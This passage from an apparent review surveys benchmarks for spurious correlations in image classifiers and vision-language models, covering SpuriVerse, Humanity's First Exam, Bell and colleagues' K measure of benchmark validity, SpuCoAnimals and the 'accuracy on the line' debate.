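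Warnings helped on SpuriVerse but not on Hard ImageNet, where naming the strongest cue in the prompt widened the gap for Qwen2-VL from 6.2 to 8.1 points. This may be because a warning on SpuriVerse steers the model away from the answer the cue suggests, which is always wrong there. On Hard ImageNet, the object is present and the right answer is always "yes", so a model that becomes more cautious loses points.

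SpurLens can find only cues that GPT-4 suggests and OWLv2 detects. *SPELUNKA* (2026) describes another automatic search, which captions pictures and uses a language model to build candidate cues from the captions. Like SpurLens, it works without labelled groups.

### Humanity's First Exam: the same question, again and again

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) also started from models' mistakes, but it tests how consistently a model can do something easy. The Google researchers collected widely shared examples of silly mistakes by AI models, sorted them by skill, and wrote new questions for each skill. They kept a question if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four tries, which is a much milder filter than ImageNet-A's.

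They then wrote four close variants of each question, and at least one model had to answer each variant wrongly at least once. One question asks for the colour of the second letter of every word in a picture. Its variants use other pictures and ask about the third letter of each word in a neon sign, the vowels in a phrase, or the second consonant of each word on a whiteboard.

Four people attempted each original question with only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. Kelly and colleagues dropped a question and its variants if fewer than three people solved the original, and removed many more after checking for ambiguity and wrong reference answers. They also dropped one variant from each remaining family. That left 136 families of four, or 544 questions, of which 316 include a picture. Most of the pictures come from an image generator, whereas the other benchmarks here are collections of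 existing photographs.

Each model answered every question six times. If *c* of the *n* = 6 answers are correct, the probability that four answers drawn from them are all correct is

$$\mathrm{pass}^{\wedge}4 = \binom{c}{4} \Big/ \binom{n}{4}$$

A model that answers a question correctly in five of six tries has a single-try accuracy of 83%, but its pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. The strictest score is the product of pass^4 across the four questions in a family, so it requires 16 correct answers in a row.

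| Model | Single try (%) | Four tries at one question, all correct (%) | Sixteen tries across a family, all correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 95.8 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 95.6 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 94.9 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 93.8 | 80.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 91.5 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 87.8 | 63.0 |

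The five best models get 96% to 98% right on a single try and average 86% on the strictest score. All of them solve every family at least once in 16 tries.

Repeating a question separates stable errors from occasional slips. GPT-6.2 Astra makes almost no slips. It answers 97.9% of the questions correctly at least once in four tries and 97.5% all four times, so it fails about 11 questions nearly every time. A cue could cause such stable errors, but so could an object too small to make out or a wrong reference answer. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the strictest score comes from questions a model never gets right and half from questions it gets right some of the time.

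The variants show whether a model fails at a skill in general or only on one version of the task. The failure is usually limited to one version. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one of the four questions. Different models also tended to fail on the same question. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. It had 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, compared with 11 for the other three questions combined. Something about that variant's picture or wording evidently causes trouble. The variants can't isolate the cause because they change the picture and the question together, but a counterfactual check of one suspected cue might.

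Kelly and colleagues used Claude Fable 5.2 to classify the causes of the wrong answers. It attributed 73% of them to visual perception, including 31% to misjudging a position, direction or path and 23% to miscounting. A second AI judge, Gemini 4 Carbon, chose the same cause in 84% of cases and put the share of perception errors at 72%. Allowing Gemini 4 Carbon to reason longer raised its strictest score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks.

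In Humanity's First Exam, the category closest to a spurious cue accounts for 8% of wrong answers. In these, the model accepts a false premise or gives the textbook answer to a famous riddle even though a key detail has been changed. Some perception errors may also involve cues, but a model can miscount overlapping keys on a ring without any misleading association. The exam therefore measures general reliability, and a low score is weak evidence that a model relies on cues.

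People also made mistakes on these questions. Individual answers to the original questions in the final set were right 90.8% of the time, even though the selection favoured questions that people had solved. The best models scored higher than that on a single try. Kelly and colleagues didn't ask people to repeat questions or attempt the variants, so human performance on the strictest score is unknown. If a person had a 90.8% chance of getting each question right and their errors were independent, they would answer all four questions in a family correctly 68% of the time, with one try at each.

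### What carries over to the models of late 2026

The published SpuriVerse and NaturalBench results cover leading commercial models only up to o3 and others from the first half of 2025. The newest model tested in SpurLens is Qwen3.5 9B, a fairly small model from February 2026. There appear to be no scores on any of these three for GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2.

The old scores probably understate what current vision-language models can do. On Humanity's First Exam, GPT-5.5 scored 84.5% on a single try and 51.7% under the strictest scoring, far below GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-5.5 was at a disadvantage because it helped to select the questions, but GPT-5.6 Sol did not and still scored only 87.2% and 54.2%. If perception improved this much within months, a 29% score on SpuriVerse from 2025 is weak evidence of how a current model would perform.

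It is less clear whether reliance on cues has fallen as fast. In SpurLens, Qwen3.5 had smaller gaps than Qwen2-VL on COCO but larger ones on 100 ImageNet classes. On those classes, Qwen3.5 reported absent objects in 18.8% of photographs with the cue, compared with 12.1% for Qwen2-VL. The team warns against ranking models by these numbers, because each model is tested on its own worst cue. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) tested 194 publicly available models on CelebA and on UrbanCars, where both the background and nearby objects are correlated with the type of car. The size and curation of the training data predicted robustness more reliably than other design choices.

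Researchers have kept building tests that isolate a cue. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) pairs original pictures with counterfactual ones to test whether a model's answers come from the image or from prior expectations. *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (2026) tests open models, including Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, on 585 NaturalBench groups cleared of overlap with training data.

CueDial, from *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026), varies how often a cue misleads. Half of each yes-or-no test set always consists of questions with one answer and no misleading cue. The other half has the opposite answer, and a share *d* of the whole set, between 0 and ½, contains a cue that contradicts it. A model's expected error is then

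$$e(d) = \tfrac{1}{2}e_{O} + d\,e_{C} + \left(\tfrac{1}{2} - d\right)e_{N}$$

where *e*<sub>C</sub> is its error rate on misleading questions, and *e*<sub>O</sub> and *e*<sub>N</sub> are its error rates on the others. Take a model that errs on 5% of ordinary questions and 40% of misleading ones. Its error is 5% when no cue misleads and 22.5% when half of the questions do. A rival that errs on 10% of both kinds looks worse on the first set and much better on the second, so the choice of the better model depends on how often cues mislead in use. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the questions but was not among the candidate models.

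*Beyond What They Say* (2026) makes a more controlled comparison than SpuriVerse. It adds an endorsement of a wrong option to the picture, the text or both, while preserving the visual evidence needed for the right answer. Any change in the answers should then come from the endorsement. This hint is artificial, though, unlike an umbrella that a model has learned to associate with rain. The paper also notes that a model can avoid the endorsed option and still choose another wrong one, and that its choice alone doesn't show whether it recognised or rejected the cue.

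## Do the benchmarks agree with one another?

Developers choose among dozens of methods for reducing a classifier's reliance on spurious cues, largely by benchmark scores. If the benchmarks measured the same ability, the methods would rank in roughly the same order on each. Bell and colleagues compared published scores for 22 methods on eight benchmarks and found that the order often changes a great deal from one benchmark to another.

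The scores came from SubpopBench, a test program that Yuzhe Yang and colleagues released in 2023. Bell and colleagues took eight benchmarks from it, two that use text and six that use images. Waterbirds and CelebA are the versions described above. The MetaShift subset used here has cats and dogs photographed indoors or outdoors, and is different from the one with benches and shelves. ImageNetBG has photographs from nine broad ImageNet classes, with backgrounds that tend to match the class. NICO++ shows objects, plants and animals in six settings, such as grass, water and dim light. CheXpert has chest X-rays, with the patient's race and gender as the cues.

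Bell and colleagues correlated the methods' worst-group accuracies for each pair of benchmarks. Waterbirds correlated mildly with CelebA and negatively with NICO++. DFR, the last-layer retraining that Kirichenko and colleagues introduced, was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++. The methods' scores varied about equally on these two benchmarks (standard deviations of 6.2 and 5.8 points), so both were still hard enough to separate the methods.

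Some of the disagreement may be noise. When Bell and colleagues ran the methods themselves, focal loss did best on NICO++ with 37.78%, followed by ReSample with 35.56% and group DRO with 33.33%. These scores equal 17, 16 and 15 correct answers out of 45, which fits a worst group of 15 test images and three training runs. If that is right, focal loss beat ReSample by one correct answer. On Waterbirds, DFR had the best published score, but LISA did best in the new runs.

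### Three requirements for a benchmark

Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a benchmark. First, a model trained in the ordinary way (ERM) must do worse on some groups than on others, because otherwise there is nothing to fix. They measure this by the standard deviation of the model's accuracy across groups. Second, different methods must get different scores, which they measure by the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.

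The third requirement is convergent validity, an idea from the theory of measurement: two tests of the same thing should give similar results. Checking it requires a number for what each benchmark tests. Bell and colleagues use the difficulty that the spurious correlation adds to the task:

$$K = \log\frac{P(Y^{\mathrm{WG}}\mid X^{\mathrm{WG}}, M_{\mathrm{RW}})}{P(Y^{\mathrm{WG}}\mid X^{\mathrm{WG}}, M_{\mathrm{ERM}})}$$

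Here *X* and *Y* are the images and labels of the worst test group. *M*<sub>ERM</sub> is a network trained in the ordinary way, and *M*<sub>RW</sub> is the same network trained with each image weighted in inverse proportion to the size of its group. On Waterbirds, a waterbird on land would get a weight of about 86 and a landbird on land about 1.4. With these weights, using the cue does little to reduce the training loss, so K measures how much better the worst group's labels fit the reweighted network than the ordinary one.

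Suppose the ordinary network gives a blond man a probability of 0.08 of being blond, and the reweighted one gives him 0.87. The second probability is about 11 times the first, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is 2.39, the value of K for CelebA. The published values are presumably averages per image, since a sum over all the blond men in the test set would be far larger. If so, the K of 1.32 for Waterbirds means that reweighting multiplies the probability of the right label by about 3.7. Reweighting has no effect on ImageNetBG, where K is −0.01. On NICO++, where K is −0.47, it makes predictions for the worst group worse, multiplying the probability by about 0.6.

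To measure convergent validity, Bell and colleagues plotted each benchmark's correlation with every other benchmark against the difference in K between the two. If K captures what the benchmarks test, the correlation should fall as the difference grows. The last column of the table below shows how much it falls per unit of K. The table covers only image benchmarks, because K depends on the type of network and text benchmarks need a different type.

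| Benchmark | K | Spread of ERM accuracy across groups (points) | Spread of worst-group accuracy across methods (points) | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
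| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |

Bell and colleagues made two of these benchmarks to check their approach. Citybirds is Waterbirds with streets and farmland as backgrounds, and it has the same K. Animals vs. Plants uses photographs from Asia and Europe, with the continent as a cue that a network can hardly detect. It still met the first two requirements, so a gap between groups and a spread between methods can both arise without a usable spurious cue. It failed only the third requirement, and that evidence is weak because each slope is based on at most ten points.

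ImageNetBG fails all three requirements, but this may be due more to SubpopBench than to the photographs. SubpopBench has no background labels for ImageNetBG, so the methods use the classes as groups. If the classes are about equal in size, reweighting by class changes almost nothing, and K would be near zero however much the networks relied on the background.

The negative K of NICO++ is consistent with its design. *NICO++* (2023) compares the dataset with older collections, including PACS, VLCS and MetaShift. It reports that NICO++ has the largest change in the images between domains and the smallest change in how images relate to labels, and it presents both as advantages. Waterbirds, by contrast, changes how often each background appears with each class, so the two benchmarks pose different problems.

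### How far K can be trusted

K changed as intended when Bell and colleagues altered Waterbirds. It rose when they strengthened the correlation or added noise to the birds, and it fell when they added noise to the backgrounds. Mutual information, the measure of correlation strength in the section on bFFHQ, stays the same however noisy the backgrounds are. Using group DRO instead of reweighting gave nearly the same values of K (a correlation of 0.97).

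But K needs accurate labels for the cue. As Bell and colleagues flipped more of these labels at random, K became less able to detect the correlation. Label errors like those in CelebA could therefore make a benchmark look less affected by its cue than it is.

The study also leaves out PACS, bFFHQ, Hard ImageNet and ImageNet-A. bFFHQ has the labels needed to calculate K. Hard ImageNet and ImageNet-A don't divide their images by a cue. On PACS, style could serve as the cue, but the held-out style has no training images to reweight. The study doesn't show whether the methods would rank in the same order on these four datasets as on Waterbirds.

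Bell and colleagues also say firmly that researchers should not use CelebA as a benchmark, although it does well on all three requirements. They object that its binary gender labels reinforce a view of gender that could harm people who don't fit it.

### Why the ranking changes

A controlled experiment shows how an easier or harder cue can reorder the methods. Joshi, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild*, put handwritten digits on coloured patches, with the usual colour for the class in 99.5% of the training images. They then changed only the size of the patch. These are the worst-group accuracies:

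| Coloured patch | ERM (%) | JTT (%) | Group DRO (%) | Group balancing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.0 | 76.4 | 74.8 | 76.8 |
| Medium | 66.0 | 65.0 | 90.4 | 92.9 |
| Small | 97.0 | 94.8 | 96.6 | 95.8 |

Group balancing draws equally from every group at each training step. It does best when the patch is large or medium, while ordinary training does best when the patch is small, though by less than half a point. JTT trains a network briefly, assumes that the images it gets wrong are the bias-conflicting ones, and repeats those images in a second round of training. This works when the cue is very easy to learn. With a medium patch, the first network also gets many bias-aligned images wrong, so JTT repeats those too, and its accuracy varies widely between runs.

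Label errors can change the ranking too. With the large patch, mislabelling 0.1% of the images lowered group DRO's score by 18 points and JTT's by only 12. Bias-conflicting images make up 0.5% of each class, so there is about one mislabelled image that looks bias-conflicting for every five that really are.

### SpuCoAnimals: two spurious correlations cut from ImageNet

Joshi and colleagues also built a benchmark, SpuCoAnimals, from ImageNet photographs. Its four classes are landbirds, waterbirds, small dogs and big dogs. Most of the birds appear on the matching background, as in Waterbirds, but they were photographed there instead of being pasted in. Most small dogs are indoors and most big dogs are outdoors. Joshi and colleagues used CLIP to label the backgrounds by comparing each photograph with phrases built from words such as "lake", "forest", "couch" and "road", so any labelling errors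 carry over into the groups.

Each class has 10,000 training photographs with the usual background and 500 with the other one. The test set has 500 photographs for each of the eight combinations of class and background. A ResNet-18 trained from random weights with ordinary training correctly classified 79% to 90% of the animals on their usual background. On the other background, it correctly classified 33% of landbirds, 12% of waterbirds, 10% of big dogs and 8% of small dogs. Random guessing among the four classes would give 25%, so the network did worse than chance on three of them, as one would expect if it used the background to choose the class.

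The random starting weights matter. Joshi and colleagues repeated the usual Waterbirds comparison with and without pretraining on ImageNet. These are the worst-group accuracies, rounded:

| Method | Waterbirds, pretrained (%) | Waterbirds, not pretrained (%) | SpuCoAnimals, not pretrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66 | 13 | 10 |
| JTT | 83 | 16 | 12 |
| EIIL | 84 | 46 | 13 |
| Group DRO | 86 | 51 | 37 |
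| Group balancing | 88 | 51 | 41 |
| DFR | 91 | 51 | 43 |
| Spare | 92 | 51 | 31 |
| Dispel | 93 | 52 | 44 |

Without pretraining, no method did much better than chance (50% accuracy) on Waterbirds. Even equal group sizes didn't help, because the training set is too small for a network to learn to recognize the birds from scratch. The usual Waterbirds scores therefore partly measure how well a method uses what the network learned from ImageNet. SpuCoAnimals is large enough to train a network from scratch, which is necessary because a network pretrained on ImageNet could already have learned from the same photographs.

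The first and last columns rank the methods in much the same order, and only Spare moves by more than one place. But the gains differ in size. JTT beats ordinary training by 17 points on Waterbirds and by only 2 on SpuCoAnimals, a difference that a developer who looked only at the ranking would miss.

Details of training can matter as much as the method. On Waterbirds with a pretrained network, data augmentation and early stopping (ending training when validation accuracy is best) raised the score of ordinary training from 66% to 80%, close to that of JTT. Augmentation also raised the score of group balancing on SpuCoAnimals from 41% to 49%, the best on that dataset. A later version of the paper, *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (2023), adds a second dataset, SpuCoSun, and covers more classes, more groups, and cues that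 networks learn more slowly.

### When ordinary and shifted accuracy rise together

A different criticism applies to PACS and similar benchmarks, which have no groups. The section on ImageNet-A described how a network's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs almost exactly predicts its accuracy on ImageNetV2. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, reported such strong correlations more widely and gave the pattern its name. A set of models shows it if every model *f* satisfies

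$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}(f)) - a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(f))\right| \le \epsilon$$

for a positive *a* and a small ε. The two accuracies are those on ordinary and on shifted test images, and Φ<sup>−1</sup> (the inverse of the normal distribution function) stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, much as the logit does.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that a benchmark with this pattern can't show whether a model avoids spurious cues. In the cows and camels example, the classifier that uses only the ground scores 99.5% on ordinary test images, and the one that uses only the animal scores 97%. If the ground still points to the right label in 99% of the shifted images, the ground classifier scores 99% there and still beats the animal classifier. It does worse only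 if that share falls below 97%. With a smaller shift, relying on the ground improves accuracy on both ordinary and shifted images, so the two rise together.

An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024), states the condition in general terms. The spurious correlation must reverse in the shifted data, or its signal must become weak enough relative to the noise. The 2025 paper derives necessary and sufficient conditions and shows that accuracy on the line disappears when they hold. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives a medical example. Many X-rays of collapsed lungs show a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that looks for the tube could miss patients not yet treated, but a test set in which most patients have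 the tube would not reveal this.

Salaudeen and colleagues then checked the datasets in two popular collections, DomainBed (which includes PACS) and WILDS, and found accuracy on the line in most of them. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 2,804 networks on PACS with sketches as the held-out domain, and found a correlation of 0.81 between accuracy on the training styles and accuracy on sketches. By this standard, PACS is a poor test of spurious correlations, which agrees with Ye and colleagues' finding that its shift is mainly a diversity shift.

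The second paper also shows that the overall pattern can hide its opposite. A program called OODSelect searches the shifted test set for a subset of images on which the more accurate networks do worse. The team chose the images with one set of networks and confirmed the result on others. This is the largest subset they found in each of four datasets with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower:

| Dataset | Shifted test images | Images in the subset | Share (%) |
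|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6 |
| Terra Incognita, wildlife at a new location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25 |
| VLCS, LabelMe photographs | 2,656 | 800 | 30 |
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77 |

In Terra Incognita, a set of pictures from automatic wildlife cameras, the subset included partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures. The images left out, such as daylight pictures of bobcats in the middle of the frame, looked more like the training data. For PACS, the subset is so small that results on it barely affect the score for all sketches.

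### Replies to the argument

Salaudeen and colleagues discuss an objection, which they trace to a 2022 paper by Wenzel and colleagues, that there is little reason to call a correlation spurious if it still helps on the shifted data as a whole. They answer that a correlation can hold in both the training and the test data and still hurt performance on some of the people or images in the test. The disagreement is partly about what "spurious" means. A developer who cares only about average accuracy in a known setting could accept the objection, but not one who needs the X-ray program to work for untreated patients.

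A negative correlation can have other causes. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, link the breakdown of the pattern to noisy data. If a photograph of a lynx is labelled "bobcat", a good network will predict "lynx" and be marked wrong, while a poor one may predict "bobcat" by luck and be marked right. Salaudeen and colleagues found correlations near zero on the images that networks most often got wrong, so random label errors probably don't explain the negative correlations in their subsets. Systematic errors, such as one annotator confusing the same two animals throughout, are harder to rule out.

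Accuracy on the line doesn't show that a cue is harmless either. On CounterAnimal, the networks that did better on the easy photographs also tended to do better on the hard ones, but all of them lost accuracy when the background changed. The networks may all use a cue to a similar degree but differ in how well they recognise animals. In that case, the benchmark can't identify which network relies on the cue least, but the cue could still cause the drop within each network, unless other differences between the photographs explain it.

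The argument is also hard to apply to vision-language models that nobody has trained on the benchmark. On the PACS subset, the zero-shot accuracies of such models had a correlation of 0.78 with their accuracies on the other styles. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness, because the models' training data may have included both sets of images or neither.

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) offers a theoretical reason why Waterbirds and DomainBed favour different methods. In Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds, the cue is simple and its link to the label changes strongly. Methods that use groups can remove the cue under these conditions, but the conditions may not hold for shifts like those in DomainBed, which are subtler and involve many features at once. The amount of data also matters. On the paper's version of Colored MNIST, ordinary training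 with 500 images scored 13 points below a network that saw only grey digits, and the gap fell to 3 points with 2,000 images. The larger gap with less data is a concern for medicine and similar fields, where, according to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), developers often have very little data and strong spurious correlations.

### Choosing a benchmark for a real problem

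Bell and colleagues recommend that a developer calculate K for the problem at hand, find the valid benchmark with the closest K, and use the method that does best on it. They tested this by treating each dataset in turn as the new problem. They compared it with two simpler rules, which pick the method with the best average over all benchmarks or over the valid ones only. These are the worst-group accuracies of the chosen methods:

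| New problem | Best on all benchmarks (%) | Best on valid benchmarks (%) | Best on the closest benchmark (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.22 | 85.37 | 87.41 |
| CheXpert | 71.82 | 74.21 | 73.95 |
| Citybirds | 89.46 | 88.16 | 88.52 |
| Colored MNIST | 70.83 | 70.99 | 71.09 |
| MetaShift | 75.90 | 80.00 | 72.31 |
| NICO++ | 33.33 | 35.56 | 35.56 |
| Waterbirds | 84.79 | 85.57 | 86.68 |
| Dollar Street | 58.65 | 58.81 | 59.25 |

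The closest benchmark gave the best result, or tied for it, on five of the eight. But averaged over all eight it came second, with 71.8%, compared with 72.3% for the valid benchmarks and 71.5% for all benchmarks. It came second because of MetaShift, whose closest valid benchmark was Colored MNIST. The method that did best on coloured digits did badly on cats and dogs, so similar values of K evidently don't guarantee similar problems.

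Dollar Street is the most realistic case. It shows household objects from around the world, and image classifiers are known to do worse on photographs from outside the West. Bell and colleagues sorted the photographs into 42 classes and used the region as the group. Choosing a method by the closest benchmark, NICO++, led to focal loss, but this gained only 0.4 to 0.6 points over the other two rules.

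Dollar Street's low K is probably more useful to a developer than the choice of method. It suggests that a spurious link between region and object is not the main cause of the errors, and Bell and colleagues question whether methods for spurious correlations are the right way to reduce Western bias. If stoves look different in different countries, photographs of more kinds of stove may help more than these methods.

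Developers who can calculate K already have a test set with labelled groups and a trained reweighted network. With little more work, they could try several methods on their own problem, starting with the four that did consistently well in the study: reweighting, ReSample, group DRO and CRT. Developers without group labels depend more on published benchmarks and can't calculate K to choose one, but they can still compare their problem with each benchmark on the likely cue, the amount of training data and the pretraining.
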